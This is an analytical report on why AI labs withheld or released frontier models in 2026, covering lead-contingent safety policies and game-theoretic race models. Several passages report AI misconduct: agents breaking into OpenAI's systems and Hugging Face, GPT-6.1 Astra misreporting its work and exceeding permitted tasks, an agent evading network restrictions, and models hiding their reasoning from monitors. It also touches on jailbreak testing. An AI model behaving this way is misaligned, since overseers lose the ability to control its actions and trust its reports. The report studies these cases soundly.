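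Independent tests confirm that Mythos Preview was unusually good at writing exploits, so the restriction was not just publicity. Anthropic's claims about finding flaws are harder to check. Epoch AI found that serious flaws recorded at 21 organizations were 142% above the 2025 baseline in April and 262% above it in May, but some of this increase may have come from extra spending on searches. In curl, a heavily checked data-transfer tool that many programs use, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. Anthropic surely benefited from the attention, but a public launch would have attracted attention too.

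### Why waiting cost Anthropic little

Anthropic kept Mythos Preview from the public for 47 days after OpenAI released GPT-5.5. It could do so partly because it had another good product. Claude Opus 4.7 was the best model Anthropic then sold to everyone, and Buntz calls it neck and neck with GPT-5.5. Opus 4.7 was ahead on SWE-bench Pro, with 64.3%. Few customers had reason to leave Anthropic for OpenAI, even though neither company offered the public a model as good as Mythos Preview.

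Selling Mythos Preview would have put Anthropic clearly ahead, at least in programming. In the step-by-step economic model, shelving a finished invention was never profitable when the leader was only one step ahead. Anthropic was in a similar position, since its public model was level with its rival's and its private one was somewhat better. The comparison is loose, but it suggests that Anthropic was not simply maximizing its profit from sales.

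Anthropic also benefited from the model without selling it. Its technical staff estimated that Mythos Preview made them about four times as productive as they would be without any AI. Anthropic calculated that this less than doubled its overall rate of progress, because research also depends on computing capacity for experiments. It investigated early claims that the model had made major discoveries on its own and found that the contributions were real but smaller than staff had first thought. Anthropic could have kept most of this benefit after a public release, so the benefit is a much stronger reason to build such a model than to withhold it. The main loss from a release would have been the computing capacity used to serve outside customers.

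### Whether a rival or better safeguards came first

Anthropic released a public version less than three months after calling existing safeguards insufficient, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026). In that time, OpenAI released a close competitor, GPT-5.5, which was on sale by April 23. Anthropic also improved its safeguards, but it did not announce that they were robust enough until June 9, and it did not say when they had reached that standard.

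Anthropic had already said on April 7 that it wanted to release models of this class, so the order of events doesn't show that GPT-5.5 caused the release. OpenAI may still have influenced the date. Anthropic wrote in June that its priority was to release Fable 5 safely as soon as it could, even if the safeguards were too broad, so Fable 5 handed most biology questions, including harmless ones, to Opus 4.8. Anthropic was evidently in a hurry, though it may have been responding to customer demand as well as to OpenAI.

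The safeguards had improved in ways that outsiders could test. Testers in an external bug bounty spent more than 1,000 hours without finding a universal jailbreak, a method that gets past a model's safeguards on every kind of request. AISI made progress towards one in a short test. It had developed a working one for GPT-5.5 in six hours, after which OpenAI updated its safeguards. Anthropic later temporarily suspended access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 without giving a reason in its notice, so the suspension isn't evidence that the safeguards had failed.

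Even after GPT-5.5 came out, Anthropic gave only its partners the cybersecurity abilities it had been worried about. Fable 5, which it released to the public, was better at programming and general work, where Anthropic was competing with OpenAI for customers. Competition may therefore have affected when Anthropic released a model of this class, but the danger of misuse better explains which abilities it withheld from the public.

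### A model of a head start for defenders

In *The Oracle's Gambit*, Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues (2026) ask how long a lab should let defenders use a new AI model before releasing it to the public. They describe a game with three players: a lab, an attacker and a defender who fixes software. The lab moves first and chooses the number of weeks, W, during which only the defender has the AI model. It can also release the AI model to the public immediately (W = 0) or withhold it from both the defender and the attacker.

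The defender and the attacker then compete over one or more software flaws for 48 weeks, each taking one action a week. The defender has to find a flaw, write a patch, test it and ship it, and users take another nine weeks to install it. The attacker has to find the flaw and write an exploit, or work one out from the defender's patch. A finished exploit does damage each week the attacker uses it, but the damage falls as more users install the patch. Better AI raises each side's chance of completing a step in a given week.

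The lab works out how the other two will play for each possible W and chooses the one with the highest payoff:

lab's payoff = defender's result − c × W,

where c is the lab's cost for each week of delay. The lab in this model therefore cares about the damage that attackers do, which a lab interested only in profit might not.

A step with a weekly success rate of κ takes 1/κ weeks on average. With Mythos Preview, for example, the attacker's rate is 0.31 for finding a flaw and 0.26 for writing an exploit, so the two steps take 3.2 and 3.8 weeks. Adding up the steps for a single flaw, and ignoring exploits worked out from a patch, gives these averages:

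| Who has Mythos Preview | Attacker has an exploit | Defender ships a patch |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody, so both use Opus 4.6 | 11.7 weeks | 13.2 weeks |
| Both | 7.1 weeks | 10.2 weeks |
| Only the defender | 11.7 weeks | 10.2 weeks |

A public release speeds up both sides but helps the attacker more, because the defender has more steps to complete. If only the defender has the new model, the patch comes before the attack on average.

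Nobody has measured the success rates. Landolt and colleagues had GPT-5.1 play five security experts and estimate the rates from benchmark results and the labs' own reports. To allow for disagreement between the simulated experts, they drew 150 random sets of rates for each of four upgrades, from GPT-4o to Mythos Preview. Giving defenders early access was the lab's best choice in 80% to 95% of the draws, and the share was highest for the upgrade from Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview. For that upgrade, the median window was 12 weeks with one flaw. With two flaws, the best window was 24 weeks.

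The percentages reflect uncertainty about the success rates but not about the cost of delay, which Landolt and colleagues had to assume. They set this weekly cost, c, at 5% of the damage an exploit does in a week when nobody has installed the patch. With two flaws, a 24-week window improves the defender's result by 3.48 in the same units before subtracting the cost of delay, so an immediate release would be better if c were above about 14.5%. They tried other costs for the Mythos Preview upgrade and still found some early access best, but how long it should last depends on the actual cost of delay, which nobody outside the lab knows.

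Anthropic waited 63 days before releasing Fable 5, much less than 168 days. But Fable 5 has safeguards that block the abilities an attacker would want. If they hold, defenders kept their head start after June 9 over anyone relying on Anthropic's models.

Landolt and colleagues do not model rival labs, and they leave competition between labs to future work. This is a serious gap, because a rival can release an equally good model that attackers can use before the window ends. Attackers could use GPT-5.5 after 16 days even though Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview, although GPT-5.5 was probably weaker at writing exploits. If Anthropic's lead in that skill was three and a half months, withholding Mythos Preview could give defenders a head start of about 15 weeks at most, even if 24 weeks would have been ideal.

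A lab that wants to protect defenders has more reason to restrict a model when the lab is far ahead of its rivals, because the restriction works for longer and the lab loses fewer sales. A lab only a week ahead can achieve very little by waiting unless its rivals restrict their models too.

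## GPT-6 Astra and the models kept inside the labs

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, to security specialists first and to ordinary customers days later. Anthropic had released its Mythos-class models in the same order, but with a gap of weeks. For part of the summer before the release, only OpenAI had Astra. How its staff used the model then is some of the best evidence of how much a lab gains from a model that nobody else can use.

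### Astra's path to customers

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), on how its researchers use AI, shows that the company was running training experiments with Astra-class models by late July, more than a month before Astra's launch. On July 20 OpenAI discovered that some of its AI agents, models that use software tools to carry out long tasks by themselves, had broken into its research systems. That month its agents had also broken into Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models. OpenAI tightened the restrictions on its training systems and, for two weeks, paused trial-and-error training of the latest models it meant to release. Astra took no part in the attack on Hugging Face, according to Gulf News' *OpenAI begins rollout of new powerful AI model GPT-6 Astra*.

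On August 7 OpenAI found early signs that Astra might reach the "critical" level for cybersecurity, the highest in its safety rules, and confined the model to more secure computers. Over the next week, the computing used for trial-and-error training of Astra-class models fell by 59.2%. Researchers moved most of the freed computing to other models. Computing for those models rose by 17.2%, which offset about 85% of the fall. These figures imply that the Astra-class share of this computing fell from about a quarter to about a tenth. A lab can therefore restrict even its own use of a model and still use most of the freed chips for other models.

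OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra on September 3 to companies in Daybreak, its cybersecurity program, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Astra As AI Race Intensifies*. Most paying subscribers and developers were to get access over the following days, but free users and those on the cheapest paid plan got none. OpenAI also built the model to refuse advanced cybersecurity tasks, according to Engadget's *OpenAI says GPT-6 Astra is 'the most intelligent and aligned model'*. Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5.1 days earlier, so OpenAI was selling its new model against a close rival.

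### What sole use of Astra was worth

Two days after the launch, Thibault Sottiaux, who leads OpenAI's coding tool Codex, wrote on X that Astra was "probably our biggest competitive advantage while it wasn't generally available" (post reproduced in Liberty, 2026, *Living One Model Ahead*). He added that productivity had jumped, so OpenAI had moved some plans forward by six months and would ship them at DevDay, its September developer conference, instead of in mid-2027.

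Sottiaux had seen the effect firsthand, and people at AI labs rarely describe the value of an unreleased model so openly. But he also runs a product that sells Astra's coding ability, so he had good reason to praise the model in its first week. His dates are slightly inconsistent, because the middle of 2027 is about nine months after DevDay. He was also describing products that OpenAI planned to ship, so his account is weak evidence about research on its next model.

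The post does not separate the benefit of having Astra from the benefit of rivals not having it. The release ended only the second, because OpenAI's staff could keep using the model. For example, Codex with Astra helped program OpenAI's own Jalapeño chip. Liberty reports that on selected parts of a gpt-oss model, AI-written programs ran 1.5 to 1.8 times faster than those written by human experts. OpenAI keeps that gain no matter who else can buy Astra. So even if the six-month figure is accurate, it overstates what OpenAI gave up by selling the model.

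Rivals gain from access to a leader's models. Meta, for example, reportedly spends billions of dollars a year on Claude, according to Liberty. OpenAI released Astra anyway, so it evidently expected to gain more from sales and the other benefits of a release than from keeping the model to itself. The choice was probably easier because OpenAI already had a stronger unreleased model.

### What OpenAI's usage figures measure

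OpenAI published its figures on internal use on September 6. It also said it had built an "automated research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI based this claim on its own metrics (Fortune, 2026).

By mid-August, OpenAI's research organization used 3.1 agent workdays for every human workday. At eight hours per workday, that is about 25 hours of agent time per person per day, or roughly one agent running around the clock. Before June, agents had worked less in total than humans. The ratio doesn't measure results, so an agent that tries the same failed repair 20 times can add as much to it as one that finds a better training method.

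The median researcher used more than $600 worth of input and output tokens a day at customer prices, and the heaviest tenth used more than $7,000. These amounts depend on which model people choose. Astra costs 2.5 times as much per token as GPT-5.6 Sol, so moving the same work from Sol to Astra would raise a researcher's daily usage from $240 to $600. OpenAI doesn't pay customer prices for its own models, so its staff have less reason than customers to use them sparingly.

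Over half of the successful tasks that would have taken a person four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention. This is the most informative of the three figures because it concerns finished work. But an AI classifier judged which tasks had succeeded, and OpenAI left out those with uncertain outcomes. Researchers also choose which tasks to give agents, so the share could fall because agents had improved or because people gave them easier work. The figure also doesn't measure how much help a task needed, which could range from a one-line correction to an afternoon of repairs.

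None of these figures measures how much faster research is going, because agents speed up only the part of the work they do. If agents did half of a project instantly, the whole project would still take half as long as before, however many agents ran. At OpenAI, people still set the priorities and judge the results, and high-level planning is a very small share of what agents write. The number of experiments per researcher reached a record in August, but OpenAI also had much more computing capacity than in 2025.

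OpenAI concludes only that agents are "meaningfully" accelerating research, and it expects overall progress to lag behind these metrics. Anthropic had similarly distinguished staff productivity from overall progress when discussing Mythos Preview. OpenAI's finance chief was less careful in *The work now within reach*, which uses the ratio of 3.1 to support a sales argument that more capable models make more kinds of work affordable.

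### Mathematical proofs from unreleased models

On September 8, five days after the first customers got Astra, OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, the question of whether the equations for fluid flow always have smooth solutions. It said that about 10,000 agents working at once had found the proof using a next-generation model "significantly more capable than GPT-6 Astra".

Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* called the result a historic breakthrough. Liberty, writing the day after the announcement, said it would be one if the proof held up. People also disputed how OpenAI had reached the result and who deserved the credit. The dispute matters because the more the proof owed to other people's work, the less it shows about the unreleased model.

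Navier–Stokes is one of the seven Millennium Prize problems, and the Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million for each. The institute considers a solution only after it has been published, at least two years have passed and mathematicians have generally accepted it. No proof announced in 2026 can have met that standard yet.

Mills (2026) reports in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* that an Anthropic mathematician presented a proof of the Riemann hypothesis made with an unreleased "research" version of Claude. The hypothesis is a statement about how prime numbers are distributed, and mathematicians have tried to prove it for more than 150 years. Mills reports no independent confirmation of the proof, so for now it is only a claim.

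OpenAI's less famous results are easier to check. In October it published 722 manuscripts from the model behind the Navier–Stokes claim, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes 722 maths papers written by a model it has not released* (2026). Many came with proofs in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. People still have to confirm that the Lean version states the right problem, but after that there is little room for error. OpenAI warned that the results without Lean proofs could contain mistakes.

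Outsiders can check a proof without access to the model that found it, whereas they would have needed access to Behemoth to check Meta's test scores for it. A lab can therefore publish proofs as credible evidence to investors and recruits that it has a stronger unreleased model, which weakens one of the reasons to release it.

But these results don't show that OpenAI was holding back a finished product. A lab nearly always has a better model in development than the one it sells, and a model that does its best work with 10,000 agents may be far too expensive for most customers. On November 24, eleven weeks after the Navier–Stokes announcement, Mills still described the model as unreleased. Eleven weeks is about as long as a typical public lead, but a lab might need at least that long to finish and test a new model.

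### What log-perplexity shows about the gap

Log-perplexity, which Jakub Pachocki prefers to rankings, gives a more systematic view of OpenAI's unreleased models. Lower scores are better. OpenAI measures it after pretraining, the phase in which a model learns to predict text, and before the later training that turns the model into a product. Pachocki published the company's scores on November 22 in OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*.

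OpenAI's graph shows a large improvement from GPT-5.2 to GPT-6.2 and a further improvement to its next internal model, according to the newsletter thezvi. Pachocki writes that OpenAI's models began to produce groundbreaking mathematics when the company switched to a model at about 0.76. So OpenAI's own data confirm that it has a better pretrained model than the ones it sells.

The graph is a poor guide to how much better that model is at useful work. The score hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came out almost three years apart, yet GPT-5 was already more than 20 points above GPT-4 on Epoch AI's index. Most of that progress came from later training, especially in reasoning, which Pachocki acknowledges the score does not capture, according to Mint's *What is perplexity metric*.

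Pachocki also expects small gains to bring larger leaps in ability as scores fall toward the lowest possible value. That minimum is unknown, but it is above zero because some of any text is unpredictable. The test sample is small, and the researcher Toby Ord suspects that the shape of the graph is partly an artifact of the measurement.

The way a lab divides text into tokens can change its score a lot. Suppose two labs' models predict a passage of 1,000 bytes equally well, but one lab splits it into 250 tokens and the other into 200:

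| | Tokens | Log-perplexity per token | Total for the passage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lab A | 250 | 0.80 | 200 |
| Lab B | 200 | 1.00 | 200 |

Lab A's model seems much better, although both labs' models assign the passage the same probability. Dividing the total by the number of bytes would remove this difference, as Mustafa Suleyman, Microsoft's AI chief, suggests. But labs would also have to use the same test text, and OpenAI's models may have an advantage on OpenAI's own code.

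Microsoft is an exception because it has access to OpenAI's test data and divides text in the same way. Suleyman reported a score of 0.819 for Microsoft's MAI-2 Base, close to that of the pretrained version of GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had first offered to selected customers about five months earlier. The gap between 0.819 and 0.76 is about 0.06, or three quarters of the 0.08 gap between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Microsoft therefore seems well behind OpenAI's internal models, at least in pretraining.

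OpenAI's figures show that its internal models are ahead of its released ones, but not whether they are ahead of the internal models at Anthropic, a closer rival than Microsoft. Anthropic has not published comparable figures, and doing so before December 14 could be legally risky because of the quiet period after its share sale, according to thezvi.

### GPT-6.1 Astra: safety or strategy

OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026 but announced on September 28 that it would not. In tests, the model sometimes misreported what it had done and went beyond the tasks it had permission for, according to *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026). It also used outside tools when this was unsafe. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it "didn't quite meet the bar". The model was better than its predecessor at finishing difficult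 tasks instead of giving up, according to Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch*, but Jain said it was hard to get this persistence without the overreach.

OpenAI's conduct in 2026 fits a safety motive for withholding models better than a strategic one. A lab with a strategic motive would withhold the model that most helped its own research and keep using it freely, while a lab worried about safety would withhold the model that behaved worst and limit its own use of dangerous models. GPT-6.1 Astra was not OpenAI's strongest model, since the mathematics model already existed. OpenAI had also restricted its own work with Astra in August. After an agent in training got around its network restrictions on September 20, OpenAI stopped training, testing and tool use for its most capable models, according to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*.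 That agent ran on a different model from GPT-6.1 Astra.

Holding the model back also hurt OpenAI, which had no replacement for GPT-6 Astra when Anthropic and Google overtook it. OpenAI was under pressure from rivals at the time, so a lack of pressure does not explain why it withheld the model.

OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on November 17, 50 days after it shelved GPT-6.1. InfoCity's *OpenAI представила флагманские модели GPT-6.2 Astra и Sol* (2026) reports that this was the company's first public model with a "high" rating for AI self-improvement, the ability to speed up the development of new AI. If OpenAI had valued a research advantage above sales, it would have kept this ability to itself. Instead, it sold the model for less than GPT-6 Astra. This is evidence against a strategic motive, but it is weaker because OpenAI kept an even better model in-house.

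GPT-6.1 Astra was probably shelved for commercial reasons as well as safety, because its faults would have made it a bad product. Few businesses want to pay for an agent that exceeds its instructions and then misreports its work. Google's delay of Gemini 3.5 Pro showed that a lab can hold back a faulty model for purely commercial reasons.

Competition may have influenced the release of GPT-6.2, which matched the price of Fable 5.2. OpenAI was also raising money at the time, at a valuation of $1.25 trillion, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026). InfoCity reports that OpenAI added monitoring and stricter filters for dangerous requests. Those filters guard against misuse by customers, but GPT-6.1's problem was that it went beyond its instructions on harmless requests. Results from the same tests on both versions would show whether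 OpenAI had fixed this problem or lowered its standard.

### A debate about ending public releases

A week after GPT-6.2 came out, Mills reported that people at OpenAI and Anthropic were debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use instead of releasing them. Some wanted to stop training new models altogether. Her account draws on more than two dozen sources familiar with the debates. They said both companies had unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones and were struggling to make them safe enough to release. One difficulty was that the most advanced models sometimes hid their reasoning from the people monitoring them or wrote a misleading version of it.

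With that many sources, the debate is very likely real, and neither company denied it in its reply. But worried employees are more likely to talk to a reporter, so we can't tell from these sources how many employees share the concern. A debate among staff is also not a company plan. Some of Mills' sources feared the opposite, that executives would put profit ahead of safety and release the models. According to thezvi, Anthropic also wrote in its share prospectus that chief executive Dario Amodei's call to slow AI development "does not describe our own model development or release timelines".

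Keeping a model internal would reduce misuse by outsiders but not the danger from the model itself. Unreleased models carried out the attack on Hugging Face, and an Anthropic spokesperson told Mills that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe". A lab mainly worried about losing control of a model would have to restrict its own use too. If it withheld the model from customers but let thousands of agents use it for research, strategy would be a more convincing explanation for the decision than safety.

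The debate is also surprising because the two companies' public models are so close. If only one of them stopped releasing new models, it would lose customers to the other, and if both stopped, they would probably lose customers to open-weight models. Some of Mills' sources think the companies could avoid part of this loss by keeping the model internal and selling products based on it for business, science and mathematics. A customer might then buy a finished analysis or a proof without being able to question the model freely, which would make the model harder for rivals to distil or use for AI research. A lab could then compete for customers, even against a close rival, without releasing its strongest model.

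## Company rules that tie restraint to the lead

A lab that holds back for safety while its rivals carry on may lose customers without making the world much safer. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have each allowed for this problem in their safety policies, but only Anthropic has made a promise that depends on whether it is ahead.

### Anthropic's promise to wait if it is ahead

Anthropic used to promise that it would not train or deploy models without adequate safeguards, whatever its rivals did. Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on February 24, replaced this with promises that depend on competitors. One applies when Anthropic is in the lead, meaning that it has built, or is about to build, a "highly capable" model and has "clear evidence that no other competitor will soon develop such a model". Anthropic will then delay development and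 deployment until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has "a significant lead".

Under version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy, a model is highly capable if it could compress two years of AI progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024, into one year. The policy does not state the lead in months or define "soon" and "significant". Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, make the final decisions on development and deployment. If they justify going ahead largely by pointing to the risks that other labs' models already create, Anthropic's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that helps choose the board, must also approve.

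Under its promise, Anthropic has to delay only if it has clear evidence about its rivals, but it can stop waiting as soon as it believes its lead has shrunk. Labs can't see each other's unreleased models, so clear evidence will be rare. Anthropic could therefore have an unreleased model a year ahead of its rivals' and still have no duty to delay.

Anthropic makes two further promises. If all competitors with highly capable models can show that they have contained the risk, Anthropic will do at least as well, delaying if necessary. If one competitor has a better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at similar cost, Anthropic will make a significant effort to match it but won't necessarily delay. None of these promises requires Anthropic to delay in a close race against a lab with weak safeguards.

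Anthropic has revised the policy several times since. In April it stated that it may pause in other circumstances too, which Anthropic (2026) describes as a clarification. The July 8 version (3.4) keeps the wording of the lead clause but changes when a model counts as highly capable. Under this version of the *Responsible Scaling Policy*, a model does not qualify if overall AI progress is steady or slowing, even if progress would be far slower without AI tools. The duty to wait can therefore begin only once progress has sped up dramatically.

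OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* of April 2025 lets the company lower its own requirements if another lab releases a model with dangerous abilities and without comparable safeguards, whether or not OpenAI is ahead. OpenAI must first rigorously confirm the release and judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change and remain more protective than the other lab. OpenAI itself decides whether it has met these conditions.

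Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* of February 2025 is less specific. It says Google's adoption of the measures may depend on whether other organizations adopt similar ones. Neither company defines a lead, so these clauses could loosen the rules for a lab far ahead of its rivals as well as for one behind them.

### How much safety a lead can pay for

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's *Racing to the Precipice* (2016) gives the standard argument for why a leader can be more cautious. In their model, several teams race to build a powerful AI. Each team has a capability x and chooses a level of safety s between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so the team with the highest x − s wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster that affects everyone. Emery, Park and Trager restate and extend this model in *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial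 Intelligence* (2022).

Suppose a team values its own safe victory at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's safe victory at 1 − e, where e measures enmity. If e is 1, the team considers a rival's safe victory as bad as a disaster.

Suppose also that complete safety takes a team ten months, that the leader is three months ahead and that e is 0.5. If the leader chooses complete safety, the second team can win by choosing a safety level just under 0.7. Winning that way is worth almost 0.7 to the second team, and letting the leader win is worth 0.5, so it chooses the lower safety level and wins. If the leader chooses 0.6 instead, the second team would have to go below 0.3 to win. Winning would then be worth less than 0.3 to it, and letting the leader win is worth 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3, so it lets the leader win. The highest safety level the leader can choose and still win is 0.6, which leaves a 40% risk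 of disaster.

In general, let Δ be the lead divided by the time that complete safety takes. The second team gains by cutting corners only if s − Δ is greater than (1 − e)s, so the leader can afford

s = Δ/e, up to a maximum of 1.

With complete safety still costing ten months, the risk of disaster is:

| Lead over the second team | e = 1 | e = 0.5 | e = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 months | 100% | 100% | 100% |
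| 1 month | 90% | 80% | 60% |
| 3 months | 70% | 40% | 0% |
| 5 months | 50% | 0% | 0% |
| 10 months | 0% | 0% | 0% |

This is the logic of Anthropic's clause, in which a leader uses its lead for safety work and stops waiting when the lead runs out. The table also shows why no fixed number of months would make a lead "significant". Three months is enough time for the necessary safety work if the labs don't much mind losing to each other, but enough for less than a third of it if they think losing is as bad as a disaster.

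### When labs do not know the gap

The table assumes that every team knows how far ahead the leader is. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman found that this knowledge can make a race more dangerous if the teams are hostile enough.

In a race between two teams with e = 1, each team is equally likely to be anywhere on a 20-month range of capability. If a team knows only its own position, its best choice is to spend half of its progress on safety. A team 12 months up the range gives up six months, which gives it a safety level of 0.6. The average risk of disaster is then 33%. If both teams can see both positions, the average risk rises to 42%. A leader that learns it is only just ahead cuts its safety sharply, while one that learns it is 15 months ahead has no reason to spend more than ten of those months on safety.

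In a preliminary draft, Emery and colleagues argue that this result depends on the extreme assumption that even the smallest advantage guarantees a win. In their two-team model, an advantage only improves a team's chances. Races are generally safer when luck matters more, and public knowledge of the gap often reduces the risk further. Teams that can't see the gap take risks in case it is small, and they stop cutting corners if they can see that it is large. But closely matched teams still become more reckless when they learn how close they are.

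AI labs are closer to the version with luck, since a lab that falls behind often regains first place within months. That favors publishing comparable figures about unreleased models. But the leading labs' public models are only weeks or months apart, and close competitors react worst to such news. Publishing the figures would therefore reduce risk mainly if the private leads turned out to be long.

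### Does the condition excuse everyone who is not ahead?

Critics object that a promise tied to the lead frees a lab from restraint when restraint matters most. *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a post in the newsletter thezvi, criticizes Anthropic for no longer promising to hold back a potentially unsafe model "if someone else did it first". The clause is looser than that. Even if no rival has released such a model, Anthropic has no duty to wait unless it has clear evidence that no rival will soon have one. The post also argues that Anthropic broke promises people had relied on, and that this makes future agreements between labs harder.

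Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's model supports the first objection. In the model, the risk is greatest when the lead is close to zero, which is when a lead condition requires no restraint. If every lab adopted Anthropic's clause, at most one would ever have to wait, and in a close race none would.

Anthropic answers that safety depends on what all developers do together. If one lab paused while others continued, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the cautious lab would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic concedes that this situation has not yet arisen, but considers it likely enough to prepare for. OpenAI's clause requires it to stay more protective than the other lab, a condition meant to prevent a race to the bottom.

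Anthropic's answer is a reasonable argument against promising to stop indefinitely while others continue, but a weaker one against shorter delays, because labs have already shown more restraint than the clause requires. Anthropic kept Mythos Preview from the public when its lead was a few months at most, and OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra just before its rivals overtook it.

### Three racing labs and a common rule

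In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, tries to calculate how much one lab's restraint achieves. The model covers a takeoff period, which begins when AI can automate the engineering work of machine learning and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. Each of three labs decides what share of its computing power to use to make its models more capable. Slower research gives safety knowledge more time to build up. A catastrophe at any lab ruins all three, and a lab that finishes earlier has a better chance of winning a commercial prize.

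A lab accepts another month of delay only if the month reduces the danger by enough. If a common rule sets the pace for all three, the required reduction is r, the monthly discount rate of 0.25%. A lab that chooses for itself requires

Nr + κ(N − 1)π = 0.75% + 7.5% ≈ 8.3%,

where N is the number of labs, κ is how strongly the prize depends on arriving early, and π is the prize's share of the industry's final value. The first term is larger than r because each lab counts only a third of the danger it creates. The second is there because each lab hopes to take the prize from the others.

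| Case | Length of takeoff | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Three labs racing | 18 months | 75% |
| Common rule that may add at most 12 months | 30 months | 47% |
| Three labs, with a prize that doesn't depend on speed | 55 months | 12% |
| Common rule without a time limit | 69 months | 6% |

The 18 months and the 75% are inputs that Gan takes from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. He also assumes that racing labs use half their computing for capability research and that the prize makes up half of the final value. He then sets κ so that racing labs would choose that level of capability research. If the takeoff period were shorter than about 13 months, no value of κ would fit. The 69 months follow from these inputs and require labs to nearly stop capability research, cutting it to 0.06% of their computing.

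One lab slowing down alone reduces the risk much less than a rule for all three, because the other two can still cause a catastrophe. Under Gan's formula, the probability of catastrophe would be about 61% if one lab slowed to the common pace and the others changed nothing, compared with 6% if all three slowed. Gan finds that the other labs would slow down part of the way, so the probability would be somewhat lower than 61%. If the prize were smaller, however, they could respond to slight restraint by speeding up. These results support Anthropic's view that acting alone achieves little, but not the stronger fear that it generally makes matters worse.

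A lead also relieves less of the pressure to hurry than it does in the older model. With Gan's numbers, when all three labs are level, finishing a month earlier raises a lab's expected payoff by about 2.5% by improving its odds of winning the prize. The gain is still about 2.1% for a lab a year ahead of two rivals that are level with each other, and 1.3% for a lab two years ahead. The leader keeps hurrying because even a year's head start gives it only a 55% chance of winning.

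Gan's model concerns the speed of research, not the release of AI systems. In the model, customers use computing power, but revenue from them does not count toward a lab's payoff. A lab could follow a common limit on research and still release every system it finished, or release none and race as fast as before.

### The White House accord and the calls to slow down

Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chip maker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on September 29, 2026. They promised four layers of safety controls and audits, but the accord has no penalties and sets no limit on speed. Gan concludes that it would not slow the race, because each lab would gain as much as before from being early. Audits could still reduce the danger if they made labs put more effort into safety. When he raises every lab's safety share from 5% to 25% of computing, the probability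 of catastrophe falls from 75% to 54%. It would fall further if the labs did not respond to the added safety by speeding up their research.

Jakub Pachocki's proposal that labs agree on common limits to development is closer to Gan's common rule. Such limits need a shared measure, and log-perplexity alone would be a poor one. It doesn't account for later training, so labs that agreed to a limit on it could keep racing at that stage. Labs would also have to verify each other's figures, because in Gan's model every lab moving at the common pace would gain by secretly speeding up.

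Dario Amodei called in September for the industry to slow down so that safety measures could catch up, and Sam Altman and Elon Musk expressed support, according to Exame's *Dona do Claude adia treinamento da próxima geração de IA* (2026). Their support is not binding, and Anthropic had kept its plans separate from the call in its prospectus.

On November 30, eleven days after its shares began trading, Anthropic paused the general release of new frontier models and moved the start of its next model's training from November to January, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. Amodei called the delays costly and said no particular safety problem had caused them. Smaller-scale research continues.

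Anthropic paused while OpenAI and Google were only a few points behind it on Artificial Analysis's index, which is further evidence that close rivals don't always force a release. The evidence is still weak, because Anthropic had released Fable 5.2 just three weeks earlier and may not have had another model ready to sell. The pause will hurt Anthropic more if a rival overtakes Fable 5.2 during it.

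Amodei does not want a complete stop. He wrote that "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first", as quoted in KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*. His argument therefore also ties restraint to a lead, but one between countries instead of companies. It would allow American labs to slow down together as long as they stayed ahead of such states.

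Anthropic will also wait 14 days before it uses a newly trained frontier model for capability research on its successors. Exame reports that Amodei suggests a legally required wait should start at 60 to 90 days. Such a law would restrict a lab's internal use of a model rather than its release. It would delay each new generation of models but leave the gap between labs roughly unchanged, because rivals would have to wait just as long. Anthropic's voluntary wait reduces its own lead by 14 days because it doesn't bind rivals.

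## AI 2027: can automated research free a leader from its rivals?

Anthropic's 14-day wait hurts it only if a new model speeds up the research that produces the next one. If the speed-up is large, the next model arrives sooner and speeds up research again. The leader might then pull so far ahead that it no longer has to match its rivals' public releases. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and colleagues, 2025) describes how this could happen at a fictional company called OpenBrain, whose rivals start out three to nine months behind.

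"AI 2027" is a scenario that its authors, who include a former OpenAI researcher, present as their best guess about the future. They drew on about 25 tabletop exercises to write it. Because they chose every event, the scenario is not evidence of what a leader would do. But it does work as an argument, because OpenBrain's decisions follow from assumptions about research speed, theft and computing capacity that readers can check.

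### What OpenBrain sells and what it keeps

The table lists OpenBrain's main decisions. Research speed is OpenBrain's rate of progress on algorithms relative to its rate without AI, so 1.5 means it makes a week and a half of ordinary progress each week.

| Date in the scenario | Best model | Research speed | Rivals | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2026 | Agent-1 | 1.5 | Several sell models at least as good as OpenBrain's public one | Release Agent-1 |
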